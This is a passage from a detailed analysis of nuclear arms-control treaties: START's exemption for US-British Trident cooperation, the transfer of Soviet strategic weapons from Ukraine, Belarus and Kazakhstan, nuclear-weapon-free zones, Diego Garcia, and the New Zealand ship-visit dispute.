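5. If the missile later went back to Kings Bay for servicing, the United States had to send another notice, because the rule covered transfers "to or from" a third state. The missile would presumably have become an American non-deployed missile again.

The United States had to notify Moscow of only some of its cooperation with Britain. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Notifications*, "items" meant those listed in the treaty's database. The United States therefore had to report missiles that changed hands, but not technical advice or its support for British tests. New START required more detail about each missile. The notification form published by the U.S. Department of Defense requires every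 item's unique identifier, so Russia could have recognised a missile that went to Britain and came back.

### The shared stock at Kings Bay

Britain has bought a share of a common stock of missiles rather than particular missiles, which makes it harder to say which country's inventory a stored missile belonged to. The transfer rule does not specify how the United States should report missiles that Britain had paid for but not yet collected. American negotiators described the work at Kings Bay as storage and "preparation for issue", which suggests that they regarded the handover to Britain as the transfer. If so, the missiles remained in the American non-deployed inventory until the handover.

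The answer made little difference to the American ceilings, because START I counted one deployed missile for every launch tube, even an empty one. The Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation notes that, as a result, some missiles in storage bunkers counted as deployed while others beside them did not. If an American submarine had 24 empty tubes and there were 40 missiles in the bunker, 24 of them would have counted as deployed. Giving 16 of the 40 to Britain would not have changed that total.

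New START did not count empty tubes as deployed missiles. Under its rules, the six American submarines based at Kings Bay had 103 deployed missiles on 1 September 2012, according to the Federation of American Scientists. START I would have counted 144, because each submarine had 24 tubes. Issuing a stored missile to Britain would not have changed either figure, because the missile was not in an American tube before or after the transfer. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes that the treaty also set no limit on non-deployed missiles.

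The exception let the United States supply a second force, on British submarines, that the treaty did not count. Handing over missiles from storage did not reduce the United States' own deployed total.

### American assurances and the Soviet reply

On 9 December 1989, more than 18 months before START was signed, the United States formally told the Soviet Union that Britain had a sovereign right to an independent nuclear deterrent, which the United States was committed to helping maintain and modernise. This help included selling Britain the Trident II, storing Britain's non-deployed missiles at Kings Bay and letting it use American test facilities. American negotiators also made clear that they would accept no START limits on this cooperation and that the treaty did not apply to British forces.

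Britain and the United States both used the Trident II missile, which created a problem for START's warhead rules. The treaty attributed eight warheads to each Trident II and barred the United States from testing or deploying it with more, but Britain could test it with any number. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* reports that American negotiators said a British test would not change the number attributed to American missiles. Even if Britain had tested the missile with ten reentry vehicles, showing that it could carry ten, each American missile would still have counted as carrying eight warheads.

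This could have let the United States test a forbidden load by calling the launch British. The chief American negotiator addressed that possibility on 11 July 1990, saying that the United States would treat any long-range ballistic missile launched from its soil as American, and that every such launch would obey the treaty's limits, including those on reentry vehicles. The launch of a British missile from a British submarine was solely a matter for Britain, even if American radar tracked it. His Soviet counterpart said these assurances satisfied the Soviet Union.

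The rules for a test therefore depended on the launch site. Launching a Trident II with ten reentry vehicles from a pad in Florida would put the United States in breach of the treaty, but launching the same missile with the same load from a British submarine in the Atlantic would not. The American promise prevented the most obvious abuse, but the United States could still have learned from a British test at sea. The United States based the commitments about its own missiles on ownership. In a later statement published by the U.S. Department of Defense, it promised to put no more than eight reentry vehicles on Trident IIs "belonging to the United States of America".

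The two delegations exchanged further statements at their final plenary meeting in Geneva on 29 July 1991, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991). The United States said that it had such a pattern of cooperation only with Britain. It also endorsed British foreign secretary Douglas Hurd's statement that Britain's force would remain "a minimum one" and would not be comparable to the American and Soviet forces.

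In its reply, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Statements* (1991), the Soviet Union took note of these points and warned that it would consider its supreme interests in jeopardy and claim the right to withdraw if the United States changed its cooperation with Britain in a way that circumvented the treaty and altered the strategic balance. Two days later, the Soviet Union confirmed that it had no similar arrangements.

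START already let either side withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, so the Soviet warning created no new right. But Moscow had now told Washington in advance what it would regard as such an event. The warning was more credible against a large expansion of the British force than a small one, because withdrawing over 20 extra British missiles would have meant giving up the limits on thousands of American warheads.

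### Whether the exception was justified

Britain's sovereignty is a good reason not to count its missiles as American. Britain had not signed START, and the United States could not promise how many missiles Britain would deploy. But that does not show that the United States should have been free to keep supplying them, because a ban on sales would have restricted an American action, as the treaty's ban on sales to every other country did.

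A better defence of the sales is that the arrangement was long-standing. Britain had planned its submarines around the American missile, and a treaty that cut off the supply would have disarmed a third country without its consent. Moscow also knew about the arrangement before it signed the treaty, and it received a description of the arrangement, so it could not have mistaken later deliveries for a secret attempt to evade the treaty.

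Notification also made the arrangement more acceptable, because Moscow could keep a running total of the missiles Britain received and returned. But the treaty did not cap that total. Hurd's statement set no cap either, since a "minimum" force can grow if a government decides it needs more to deter an attack.

The main objection is that Britain is an American ally, so Russia could expect to face both forces in a war. Britain's four Trident submarines were built with 16 missile tubes each. If START I had counted their missiles as American, at eight warheads each, the American total would have risen by 512. That is about 9 per cent of START I's ceiling of 6,000 but 33 per cent of New START's ceiling of 1,550. New START would have counted only the warheads actually on the missiles, probably far fewer than 512. Even so, an uncounted force of constant size matters more as the counted forces shrink,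 which helps explain why Russia again wants British weapons included.

The exemption also favoured the United States. Its wording applied equally to both parties, but the Soviet Union had no such arrangement to protect. The Warsaw Pact had ended earlier that month, and no Soviet ally had ever had a comparable force built around Soviet missiles.

The exception was a reasonable concession in 1991, when the British force was small beside the American and Soviet ones, but nothing in the treaty kept the British force small. The parties could have exempted only a fixed number of missiles for Britain, plus replacements for any it retired or used in tests. That would have limited American sales without imposing a ceiling on Britain under a treaty it had not signed.

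### How a cut-off date works

Both START treaties exempted patterns of cooperation that existed when the treaty was signed, not when it entered into force. New START was signed on 8 April 2010 and entered into force on 5 February 2011 (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). A party could not create a new arrangement in the ten months between those dates and claim that it was exempt.

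The table applies New START's rule to four imaginary transfers while the treaty was in force.

| Transfer | Result |
|---|---|
| The United States supplies more Trident IIs to Britain | Exempt, though Russia could object to a large increase |
| The United States sells Britain a new type of long-range missile | Exempt on the American reading; Russia could dispute it |
| The United States sells Trident IIs to Japan | Prohibited |
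| Russia gives intercontinental missiles to Belarus | Prohibited |

The second case is uncertain because a date sets when a relationship must have begun, but not what it includes. In 1991 the United States said that its cooperation with Britain "currently includes" the sale of Trident II. The Soviet Union replied that it "currently consists of" supplying that missile. The American analysis of New START interprets this pattern of cooperation broadly, as maintaining an independent British deterrent, whatever the weapon. It also records that Russia understood the pattern as the two sides had described it during the START I talks, when they used these two different phrases.

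A cut-off date prevents an exemption from spreading to new allies. Russia cited NATO's practice under the NPT to defend its arrangement with Belarus. Under New START, it could not have cited the Trident sales to justify giving Belarus intercontinental missiles, because Russia had no such arrangement in April 2010. A rule with a cut-off date is easier to enforce but harder to defend as fair, because states that already had an arrangement keep an advantage that others cannot acquire.

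Each new treaty also resets the cut-off date for exempt arrangements. START I expired in December 2009, four months before New START was signed. Under the wording of Article XIII, an arrangement begun in those months would have been exempt. No bilateral ban on transfers has applied since New START expired in February 2026. If Russia began supplying Belarus with intercontinental missiles without warheads, and a later treaty copied Article XIII unchanged, Russia could claim that the arrangement was exempt because it existed at signature. The drafters could prevent this by naming the exempt relationship or choosing an earlier cut-off date.

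## Soviet strategic weapons in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan after 1991

START banned foreign bases, but the ban could not keep weapons from ending up abroad if a party broke up. When the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, 445 of its long-range missiles and heavy bombers were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. Without being moved, they were now in three countries that had never signed the treaty.

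The inventories in the table come from Budjeryn's *Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (2022) and Pifer's *The Trilateral Process* (2011). The bomber column uses START's figure of eight warheads for each of these bombers.

| State | Missiles (warheads on each) | Missile warheads | Heavy bombers | Bomber warheads under START | START total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 130 SS-19 (6), 46 SS-24 (10) | 1,240 | 44 | 352 | 1,592 |
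| Kazakhstan | 104 SS-18 (10) | 1,040 | 40 | 320 | 1,360 |
| Belarus | 81 SS-25 (1) | 81 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Total | 361 | 2,361 | 84 | 672 | 3,033 |

These 3,033 warheads were about half of the 6,000 that START would allow the whole Soviet side. The actual number was higher, because Ukraine had about 600 cruise missiles for its bombers and Kazakhstan had 370. Ukraine also had some 2,500 tactical warheads and Belarus had more than 100, none of which START covered.

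### Who could launch the missiles

On 25 December 1991 Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet president, gave the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia. Yeltsin shared launch authority with Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, who commanded the joint forces of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), the loose association that replaced the Soviet Union. The chain of command and the underground cables led to Moscow, but the silos, air bases, crews and guards were in the republics.

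Under an agreement that the CIS leaders signed in Minsk on 30 December, the Russian president would decide on any use of nuclear weapons in agreement with the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. The agreement promised these three leaders a veto but did not give them any codes. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol to the START Treaty* holds that Russia's duty to seek another state's agreement before using a weapon does not give that state "control" under the NPT. The United States had reasoned the same way about its allies in the 1960s.

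### Why two accounts were not enough

START counted weapons against two totals, one for the United States and one for the Soviet Union. If Russia alone had taken over the Soviet total, every missile in Ukraine would have been a Russian weapon permanently based abroad, which START prohibited. Russia also had no authority to let American inspectors into Ukrainian bases. Giving Ukraine its own total would have suggested that it was a nuclear power, contrary to the NPT. If the missiles had counted toward no country's total, half of the permitted Soviet warheads would have been free of any limit.

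American officials at first preferred to keep START bilateral. In January 1992 Reginald Bartholomew, an under secretary of state, proposed in the four republics' capitals that only Russia ratify the treaty and that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan make separate agreements with Moscow. For a time, negotiators considered calling these three "basing countries", the INF Treaty's term for hosts such as West Germany. All three refused because they wanted recognition as successors to the Soviet Union, equal to Russia.

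Andrei Kozyrev, the Russian foreign minister, objected that a state about to join the NPT as a non-nuclear member should not be a party to a treaty about nuclear arsenals. Budjeryn replies that this was not strictly correct, since START limited missiles, bombers and launchers and only estimated the number of warheads from them. Kozyrev's argument also ignored the practical leverage of the three governments, which could close their bases to inspectors or obstruct the removal of the weapons. By April the United States was drafting a protocol for five parties.

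### The Lisbon Protocol

Representatives of the five states signed the protocol in Lisbon on 23 May 1992. The text, published as *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union, made four main changes:

- Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine became parties to START and assumed the Soviet obligations.
- The four had to arrange among themselves how to meet the treaty's limits, make verification work consistently and divide the costs.
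- For the Soviet side, "national territory" now meant the combined territory of all four.
- Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states "in the shortest possible time".

The new definition of national territory removed the conflict with START's ban on basing strategic weapons abroad. Under START, an SS-19 in a Ukrainian silo was on national territory, whoever owned it. If the missile and its warheads went to Russia, they stayed within the same national territory and counted toward the same total.

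The protocol set no quotas for the individual states. If the four together had still had 6,300 attributed warheads at the end of START's seven-year reduction period, they would have exceeded their shared limit by 300, but the protocol had no rule for deciding which state was responsible. The CFE Treaty had avoided this problem by requiring each member of a group to declare its own maximum.

Letters from the leaders of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine partly filled the gap. Each leader promised to eliminate all nuclear weapons on his country's territory within the seven years. Ukraine, for example, would have broken its promise by keeping even one strategic missile after that, whatever the four states' total. All four therefore had START duties, including admitting American inspectors, but only Russia would have any weapons left to count at the end. The three governments made their promises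 in letters because they would not accept a protocol that singled them out. The United States treated the letters as legally binding once START was ratified.

Belarus promised to remove its missiles on condition that Russia was ready to receive them. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, claimed a "right to control over the non-use" of the weapons in Ukraine. Kozyrev attached a statement saying that Russia already regarded all three states as non-nuclear.

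The treaty's compliance commission also kept two sides, although it now had five members. Under the US State Department's *Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission Agreement Number 1*, the United States could call a special session over the conduct of any of the four successor states, and any of them could call one over American conduct. The successor states could not call one over each other's conduct, so Ukraine had to take any complaint about Russia elsewhere. Their largest dispute was over who owned the weapons.

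### Ukraine's claim to own the weapons

On 24 August 1991, immediately after declaring independence, Ukraine's parliament, the Rada, placed all military units in the country under its own authority, according to the Arms Control Association's *Ukraine's Nuclear Predicament and the Nonproliferation Regime*. Ukraine later claimed all Soviet property on its territory. Some of these units and property belonged to the nuclear forces.

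In April 1992 the Ukrainian defence ministry began to assert "administrative control" over the strategic forces. Officers and soldiers of the rocket forces could swear loyalty to Ukraine, leave the service or go to Russia. Ukrainian troops took over daily operation and maintenance of the missiles, while Russian headquarters still did some of the operational planning.

The Rada then went further than the government. In April 1993, 162 of its 450 deputies signed a statement calling Ukraine a nuclear state. In July the Rada declared, in a foreign policy doctrine passed by 226 votes to 15, that Ukraine had acquired its own nuclear weapons "for historical reasons" but would not use them. On 18 November it ratified START with conditions that undid much of the Lisbon bargain. In its ratification resolution, the Supreme Rada of Ukraine (1993) declared the warheads Ukrainian state property, rejected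 the promise to join the NPT, and said Ukraine had to eliminate only 36 per cent of its launchers and 42 per cent of its warheads.

Those percentages were close to the cuts that START required of the whole Soviet arsenal, so the Rada was in effect claiming a proportional share of the Soviet limit. If they had been applied to the START count for Ukraine, the country would have kept about 140 missiles and bombers and 920 warheads. But the Lisbon Protocol set no national quotas, and Kravchuk's letter had promised that Ukraine would keep none of these weapons.

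The resolution based ownership partly on a 1983 Vienna convention on the property of states that break up. That convention has never entered into force, and it would have supported Ukraine only in part. Under its terms, a dissolved state's land and buildings go to the successor state where they are located. So does movable property connected with the old state's activity in that territory, and the successors divide the rest in fair proportions. A silo near Pervomaisk would clearly have been Ukrainian, but a missile aimed at the United States had little to do with governing Ukraine, so Ukraine had a better claim to a share of the arsenal's value than to the missile itself.

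Some deputies also argued that Ukraine could not promise to eliminate weapons it did not own. This argument is weak, because Kravchuk's letter covered all nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and a state does not have to own weapons to promise that none will remain on its territory.

Russia replied that the warheads had never been Ukraine's. Russian diplomats argued that if Ukraine did own them, it could not join the NPT as a non-nuclear state, and that the treaty had no category for a state that owned nuclear weapons temporarily. Russia did accept in practice that the missiles, silos and bombers were Ukrainian property, which Pifer points out saved it the cost of destroying them. In the late 1990s Russia bought back some of the SS-19s and bombers, paying mostly by reducing Ukraine's debts.

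American officials tended to agree with Russia about who owned the warheads but mostly avoided the argument. They insisted, however, that Ukraine had a right to the economic value of the highly enriched uranium inside them. Once diluted, the uranium could fuel power reactors, so negotiators could put a price on Ukraine's claim without deciding who owned the warheads.

### The settlement of 1994

Russia and Ukraine nearly settled the fate of the warheads in Ukraine on their own. In September 1993, Yeltsin and Kravchuk announced at Massandra in Crimea that Ukraine would send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel. The deal collapsed almost at once, amid criticism in Kyiv and a dispute over whether a Ukrainian adviser had deleted the word "all" from the agreement on transferring the weapons. The United States then became a full participant in the talks.

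Presidents Clinton, Yeltsin and Kravchuk signed the Trilateral Statement in Moscow on 14 January 1994. Ukraine agreed to transfer every strategic warhead on its territory to Russia for dismantling. Russia would simultaneously send Ukraine fuel rods containing low-enriched uranium to compensate for the highly enriched uranium in those warheads. In the first ten months, Ukraine had to deliver at least 200 warheads, and Russia had to deliver fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the shipments and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling missiles, silos and bombers.

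The presidents put the two most sensitive terms in private letters. Kravchuk promised to complete the transfers by 1 June 1996, a date he wanted to keep from critics at home. Yeltsin promised compensation for the tactical warheads that Russia had already removed, which the Russian government kept private so that other former Soviet republics would not ask for the same. The two governments later agreed that Russia would write off between $400 million and $520 million of Ukrainian debt.

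On 3 February 1994 the Rada ratified START again, by 260 votes to 3, without the conditions it had set in November 1993. On 16 November that year it approved accession to the NPT, by 301 votes to 8, but still described Ukraine as an owner of nuclear weapons. American and British lawyers thought they could accept this as the accession of a non-nuclear state, but Russia's foreign ministry asked for clarification.

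The parties resolved the matter in time for a summit in Budapest on 5 December 1994, where Ukraine's new president, Leonid Kuchma, handed over the instrument by which his country joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and START entered into force. In the Budapest Memorandum, the United States, Russia and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, to refrain from force and economic coercion against it, and to consult if questions arose about these commitments. American officials deliberately wrote "assurances" rather than "guarantees" and made the document politically but not legally binding. Russia broke its assurances by seizing Crimea in 2014 and again by invading the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

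| State | Parliament approved START | Joined the NPT | Last warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | July 1992 | February 1994 | April 1995 |
| Ukraine | February 1994 | December 1994 | 1 June 1996 |
| Belarus | February 1993 | July 1993 | November 1996 |

Belarus was the first of the three states to join the NPT but the last to give up its weapons. In July 1995 its new president, Lukashenko, suspended the removal of the last 18 missiles, saying that Belarus and Russia would soon unite anyway. Russia had to send its defence minister to Minsk to restart the withdrawal. Nearly three decades later, Lukashenko announced that Russian warheads had returned. In Ukraine, the last silo that counted under START was destroyed in 2001.

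### Whether Ukraine ever had control

Ukraine never controlled the Soviet strategic weapons on its territory, if control means the power to launch them. The codes and the command system were Russian, and Russia had removed the firing devices from the warheads in Ukraine's storage bunkers. Shortly after independence, officers of the 43rd Rocket Army, which ran the missiles in Ukraine, explained to government officials what an independent nuclear force would require. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet nuclear tests. It would have needed its own launch system, a supply of tritium (a gas that boosts the explosion but decays over time) and replacements for warheads that lasted 10 to 15 years at most. This would have cost billions of dollars.

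Ukraine could prevent a launch, at least later on. According to statements from Moscow and Kyiv, a launch from Ukrainian soil came to require orders from both the Russian rocket forces' headquarters and the Ukrainian president. Ukraine also had custody of the warheads. In the autumn of 1993, American officials learned that Ukrainian troops alone guarded them, and that Ukrainians also manned the launch posts and bombers. The officials had assumed that Russian soldiers guarded the warhead bunkers, with Ukrainians in an outer ring. Some of them thought Ukraine might be technically able to gain the ability to launch the weapons itself, although they considered Russian warnings about this exaggerated.

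The evidence fits Kravchuk's phrase about controlling "non-use" better than the Rada's claim to a nuclear arsenal. Ukraine could probably have stopped Russia from firing the missiles but could not have fired them itself. The ability to block a launch is not enough to make a state a nuclear power under the test President Johnson proposed in 1966.

Even so, Ukraine came closer to control than any country that now hosts American bombs. American troops guard those bombs, but Russia had no guards at the Ukrainian bunkers. Ukraine had physical possession of the weapons, and with enough time and money it might have replaced the missing parts. The missile divisions in Belarus stayed under the joint command and passed to Russian jurisdiction in July 1992. Stanislav Shushkevich, then head of the Belarusian parliament, told deputies that Belarus did not control the weapons and had nothing to do with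 them.

### Soviet tanks and missile defences

The Soviet Union's conventional weapons were easier to divide, because each new state was allowed to keep some. In January 1992, Bartholomew suggested that the CFE Treaty, unlike START, should become an agreement among all the successor states, each with its own share of the equipment limited by the treaty.

On 15 May 1992, eight days before the Lisbon signing, the eight successor states with land in the CFE area agreed on those shares in Tashkent. They divided the Soviet entitlement of 13,150 tanks as follows:

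| State | Tanks |
|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 |
| Belarus | 1,800 |
| Armenia | 220 |
| Azerbaijan | 220 |
| Georgia | 220 |
| Moldova | 210 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 |

Only states with territory in the area took part in the division, which excluded the Central Asian states entirely outside it. Kazakhstan had only a strip of land there and received no tanks. Each state then had to keep to its own limit. With 4,180 tanks, Ukraine would have been 100 over its limit even if the eight states together had fewer than 13,150. Under the Lisbon Protocol's shared limit, 100 extra warheads in Ukraine could have been offset by 100 fewer in Russia during the reduction period.

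In September 1997, the five START parties signed a memorandum on succession to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. The memorandum, printed in the Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents*, combined a shared limit with individual duties. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine could together have one area with missile defences and no more than 15 launchers at test ranges. The treaty's ban on giving such systems to other states did not apply to transfers among the four.

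Article III made each successor state responsible for applying the treaty "with regard to its territory and with regard to its activities", wherever it carried them out. The Soviet Union's main test range for missile defences, Sary Shagan, is in Kazakhstan. If Russia had carried out a prohibited test there, Russia would have been responsible for the test and Kazakhstan for what happened on its territory, and neither could have avoided responsibility by blaming the other. Russia would also have breached the treaty if it had carried out a prohibited test outside all four countries.

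Article V of the memorandum dealt with facilities that the break-up had left in countries outside the ABM Treaty. A successor state could keep using one if the host agreed and the use complied with the treaty. This would have covered the early-warning radar that Russia operated at Gabala in Azerbaijan. Russia would have remained bound by the treaty, while Azerbaijan would have taken on no obligations under it. All five signatories had to ratify the memorandum, and it never entered into force. The United States withdrew from the treaty in June 2002.

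## Bans on hosting foreign nuclear weapons

Kazakhstan sent its last Soviet warheads to Russia in 1995 and has belonged to a nuclear-weapon-free zone since 2009. Members of such a zone promise by treaty to keep nuclear weapons off their territory, including those of other countries. Five such regional treaties bind more than 100 states. Hood found that Articles I and II of the NPT do not settle whether stationing is lawful. Article VII, however, recognises states' right to conclude regional treaties that keep nuclear weapons out altogether.

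A nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty binds the host but doesn't limit how many weapons the owner has. Suppose the United States kept 20 bombs in the Philippines, which belongs to the Southeast Asian zone. The Philippines would be in breach, but it could return to compliance once the United States moved the bombs to Guam or South Korea. The United States would still own all 20. START's ban on foreign basing, by contrast, bound the owner, which therefore could not have moved a missile from one ally's territory to another's.

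### Stationing and transit

NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaties* (2026) reproduces the five treaties. They differ most on weapons that are passing through.

| Treaty | What a member must keep out | Port visits and overflight | Transport overland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco (Latin America and the Caribbean, 1967) | "Receipt, storage, installation, deployment and any form of possession" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
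| Rarotonga (South Pacific, 1985) | "Stationing" | Each member decides | Banned as a form of stationing |
| Bangkok (Southeast Asia, 1995) | Stationing, and possession or control by another state | Each member decides, "on being notified" | Not in the definition of stationing, but the ban on possession may cover it |
| Pelindaba (Africa, 1996) | "Stationing" | Each member decides | Banned as a form of stationing |
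| Semipalatinsk (Central Asia, 2006) | Stationing, storage, and any form of possession or control | Each member decides | Each member decides |

The Treaty of Tlatelolco does not address transit. This could have caused a dispute, because keeping nuclear weapons aboard a warship in port is a form of possession on the host's territory. The commission that prepared the treaty held that each member kept the power to grant or deny transit. When the United States ratified one of the treaty's protocols, it relied on this view in a declaration printed in the United Nations' *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1971).

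Under the Treaty of Rarotonga, an American ship with a nuclear bomb aboard could call at Fiji if Fiji agreed. If the crew unloaded the bomb and drove it to an airfield, Fiji would breach the treaty, which defines stationing to include transport on land. The Treaty of Semipalatinsk allows each member to decide on transit by land, "without prejudice" to the treaty's purposes, so Kazakhstan could let a Russian train carry warheads across its territory.

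None of the five treaties specifies how long a visit may last, so a submarine that stayed in a member's port for three months would raise the same question as the American submarines at Holy Loch.

Under the law of the sea, foreign ships do not need a state's permission to pass through its territorial sea without stopping ("innocent passage") or to use international straits. The zone treaties leave these rights untouched, so a member cannot guarantee that its coastal waters are free of nuclear weapons. Mongolia, which has no coast, has gone further than any of the five zones. Its national law, in force since 2000, prohibits anyone from carrying nuclear weapons or their parts across its territory.

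### What the nuclear powers promise

A zone's members cannot bind outsiders, so each treaty has protocols for the five nuclear-weapon states to ratify. In all five zones the nuclear powers are asked to promise two things: that they will not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members, and that they will not contribute to a violation of the treaty. The second promise gives the owner a duty to match the host's. The NPT Briefing Book lists the position on 12 March 2026:

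| Zone | Have ratified these promises | Have not |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America and the Caribbean | All five | None |
| South Pacific | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States (signed 1996) |
| Southeast Asia | None | All five; none has signed |
| Africa | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States (signed 1996) |
| Central Asia | Britain, China, France, Russia | United States (signed 2014) |

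If the United States stationed a nuclear bomb in Panama with Panama's consent, both countries would violate their treaty obligations. If it did the same in Fiji, Fiji would violate its obligations, but the United States would not violate any protocol in force for it. Its only obligation would be the general duty not to defeat the purpose of a treaty it has signed.

No state has signed the Bangkok protocol, largely because of the area it covers. The Southeast Asian zone includes its members' exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, and the protocol bans any use of nuclear weapons "within" the zone. A nuclear power could read this as banning its submarines from firing nuclear weapons from those waters at a target thousands of kilometres away.

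States have also attached conditions when ratifying. In 1971 the United States declared that a Latin American state that attacked with a nuclear power's help would violate its own obligations, which left room for an American nuclear response. In February 2026 the 33 Latin American and Caribbean members again asked four states to revise or withdraw their declarations.

### Diego Garcia

A ban on hosting depends on knowing whose territory a base stands on. Diego Garcia, an island in the Chagos Archipelago in the Indian Ocean, has a large American and British base. Britain governs the archipelago, but Mauritius, a member of the African zone, claims it. In 2011 President Obama asked the Senate to approve the African protocols. The State Department analysis sent with his request, in the U.S. Senate's *Protocols I and II to the African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty* (2011), explains how the negotiators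 handled the dispute.

The zone includes every island that the Organization of African Unity considered part of Africa, and the organization had supported Mauritius's claim to Diego Garcia in a 1980 resolution. Mauritius insisted that the treaty recognise its claim. The negotiators drew the archipelago inside a broken line on the treaty's map and added a footnote that it appeared "without prejudice to the question of sovereignty". When Britain ratified the treaty's protocols, it declared that it had no doubt about its sovereignty over the islands and accepted no obligation for them.

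The American analysis concludes that Diego Garcia lies within the zone's geographic area but is not part of its "territory", because no member controls it. Neither the treaty nor its protocols would therefore restrict the base. A gap in Pelindaba's protocols strengthens this argument. Tlatelolco has a protocol for outside states that are responsible "de jure or de facto" for territory in its zone, which avoids the question of who is sovereign. Pelindaba's equivalent uses the same words but is open only to France and Spain, so Britain could not have signed it.

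The argument's weakness is that it depends on British sovereignty. The analysis itself says that it holds "as long as the United Kingdom maintains the current situation". In May 2025 Britain signed an agreement to recognise Mauritius as sovereign over the whole archipelago and keep extensive rights over Diego Garcia for 99 years so that the base could continue. Once that agreement is in force, Diego Garcia will be the territory of a zone member, and Article 4 of Pelindaba will require Mauritius to prohibit stationing there. Britain's own position would change too, because it has promised not to contribute to violations of the treaty and its declaration about the islands rests on a sovereignty it would have given up.

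The base could still operate in most respects. Pelindaba covers nuclear weapons but not the aircraft or submarines that carry them, and Mauritius could permit visits by nuclear-armed ships but not the storage of nuclear bombs. The United States does not disclose whether it has ever kept nuclear weapons on the island, so outsiders cannot tell whether the transfer would force it to remove any. The State Department also wanted to declare that stationing excludes the "temporary off-load or transshipment" of nuclear weapons. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with the treaty's definition of stationing, which includes transport on land, and other parties would not have to accept it.

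The question remains hypothetical because the agreement stalled when the bill to implement it failed to pass in Britain's Parliament. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026), Washington had withdrawn its support amid quarrels over Greenland and over Britain's refusal to let it use the island for offensive operations against Iran. In September the British defence secretary acknowledged that the agreement could not proceed without American backing. The British and Mauritian prime ministers met on 4 November and agreed to work on a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). Mauritius's foreign minister said on 27 November that his country would otherwise decide on another course, according to ANI's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago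 Agreement Deal* (2026).

### Central Asia's earlier treaty with Russia

Three of the five members of the Central Asian zone (Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan) are also Russia's allies under the Collective Security Treaty of 1992. If one party to that treaty is attacked, the others must help it, including with military aid. Under Article 12, the zone treaty "does not affect the rights and obligations" of its members under earlier treaties. Britain, France and the United States objected for years that Russia could use this clause to bring nuclear weapons into the zone, and did not sign the zone treaty's protocol until 2014.

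Suppose Kazakhstan came under attack and Russia asked to station warheads there. Russia could argue that Article 12 preserved its 1992 promise to help with whatever means it had. Kazakhstan could answer that the 1992 treaty does not mention nuclear weapons and gives Russia no right to place them anywhere, so Article 12 preserves no such right. Kazakhstan's reading is better, because Article 12 also requires members to take "all necessary measures" to implement the zone treaty, and a duty to help an ally does not oblige the ally to accept every form of help. But if Kazakhstan wanted the warheads, Article 12 would give both governments an argument that the other zone treaties do not offer.

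Article 12 works like START's exemption for existing patterns of cooperation, except that the cut-off is entry into force rather than signature. The zone treaty entered into force in March 2009, two and a half years after it was signed, so a member could have concluded a new agreement in between. A treaty like the one Russia signed with Belarus in 2024 would come too late to qualify. Russia has ratified the protocol, so if it stationed weapons in a member state and its reading of Article 12 were wrong, both it and the host would be in breach.

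### Ships that may or may not be armed

From the late 1950s the United States refused to say whether any particular ship, aircraft or base had nuclear weapons. Officials said this policy of "neither confirming nor denying" kept an enemy from knowing which ships to attack first. It also spared allied governments from having to justify weapons in their harbours.

The policy prevents a host from counting the foreign nuclear weapons on its territory. If a treaty allowed a country no more than five, and four American destroyers visited in one month, the host could not tell whether it was within the limit. The captains would not say what they carried, and the host could not search the ships, because warships are immune from inspection by foreign authorities. The total might be zero or several dozen. A limit of zero has the same problem. Tlatelolco requires each member to report twice a year that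 no prohibited activity has occurred on its territory, but a host that does not know what visiting ships carry cannot be sure its report is true.

New Zealand's Labour government, elected in 1984, decided to judge for itself whether each visiting ship carried nuclear weapons. Early in 1985 it refused a visit by the USS Buchanan, an ageing destroyer that could carry nuclear depth charges. New Zealand suggested that the United States instead send a type of frigate that could not carry nuclear weapons, but the United States declined. American officials objected to the procedure as well as to the refusal. If New Zealand admitted only ships that it believed had no nuclear weapons aboard, anyone could infer from an approval that the ship probably had none, and other allies might adopt the same test.

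Washington cancelled joint exercises, restricted intelligence sharing and, in August 1986, suspended its security obligations to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, their alliance with Australia. The New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act, which people often blame for the break, came later, in June 1987, and put the existing policy into statute. The prime minister may approve a foreign warship's entry into internal waters only if "satisfied" that it will carry no nuclear explosive device. The act also bans nuclear-powered ships, whatever their weapons.

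The Treaty of Rarotonga let each member decide whether to admit foreign ships that might carry nuclear weapons, so it did not require New Zealand's ban. Australia belongs to the same zone and went on accepting American ships without asking what they carried.

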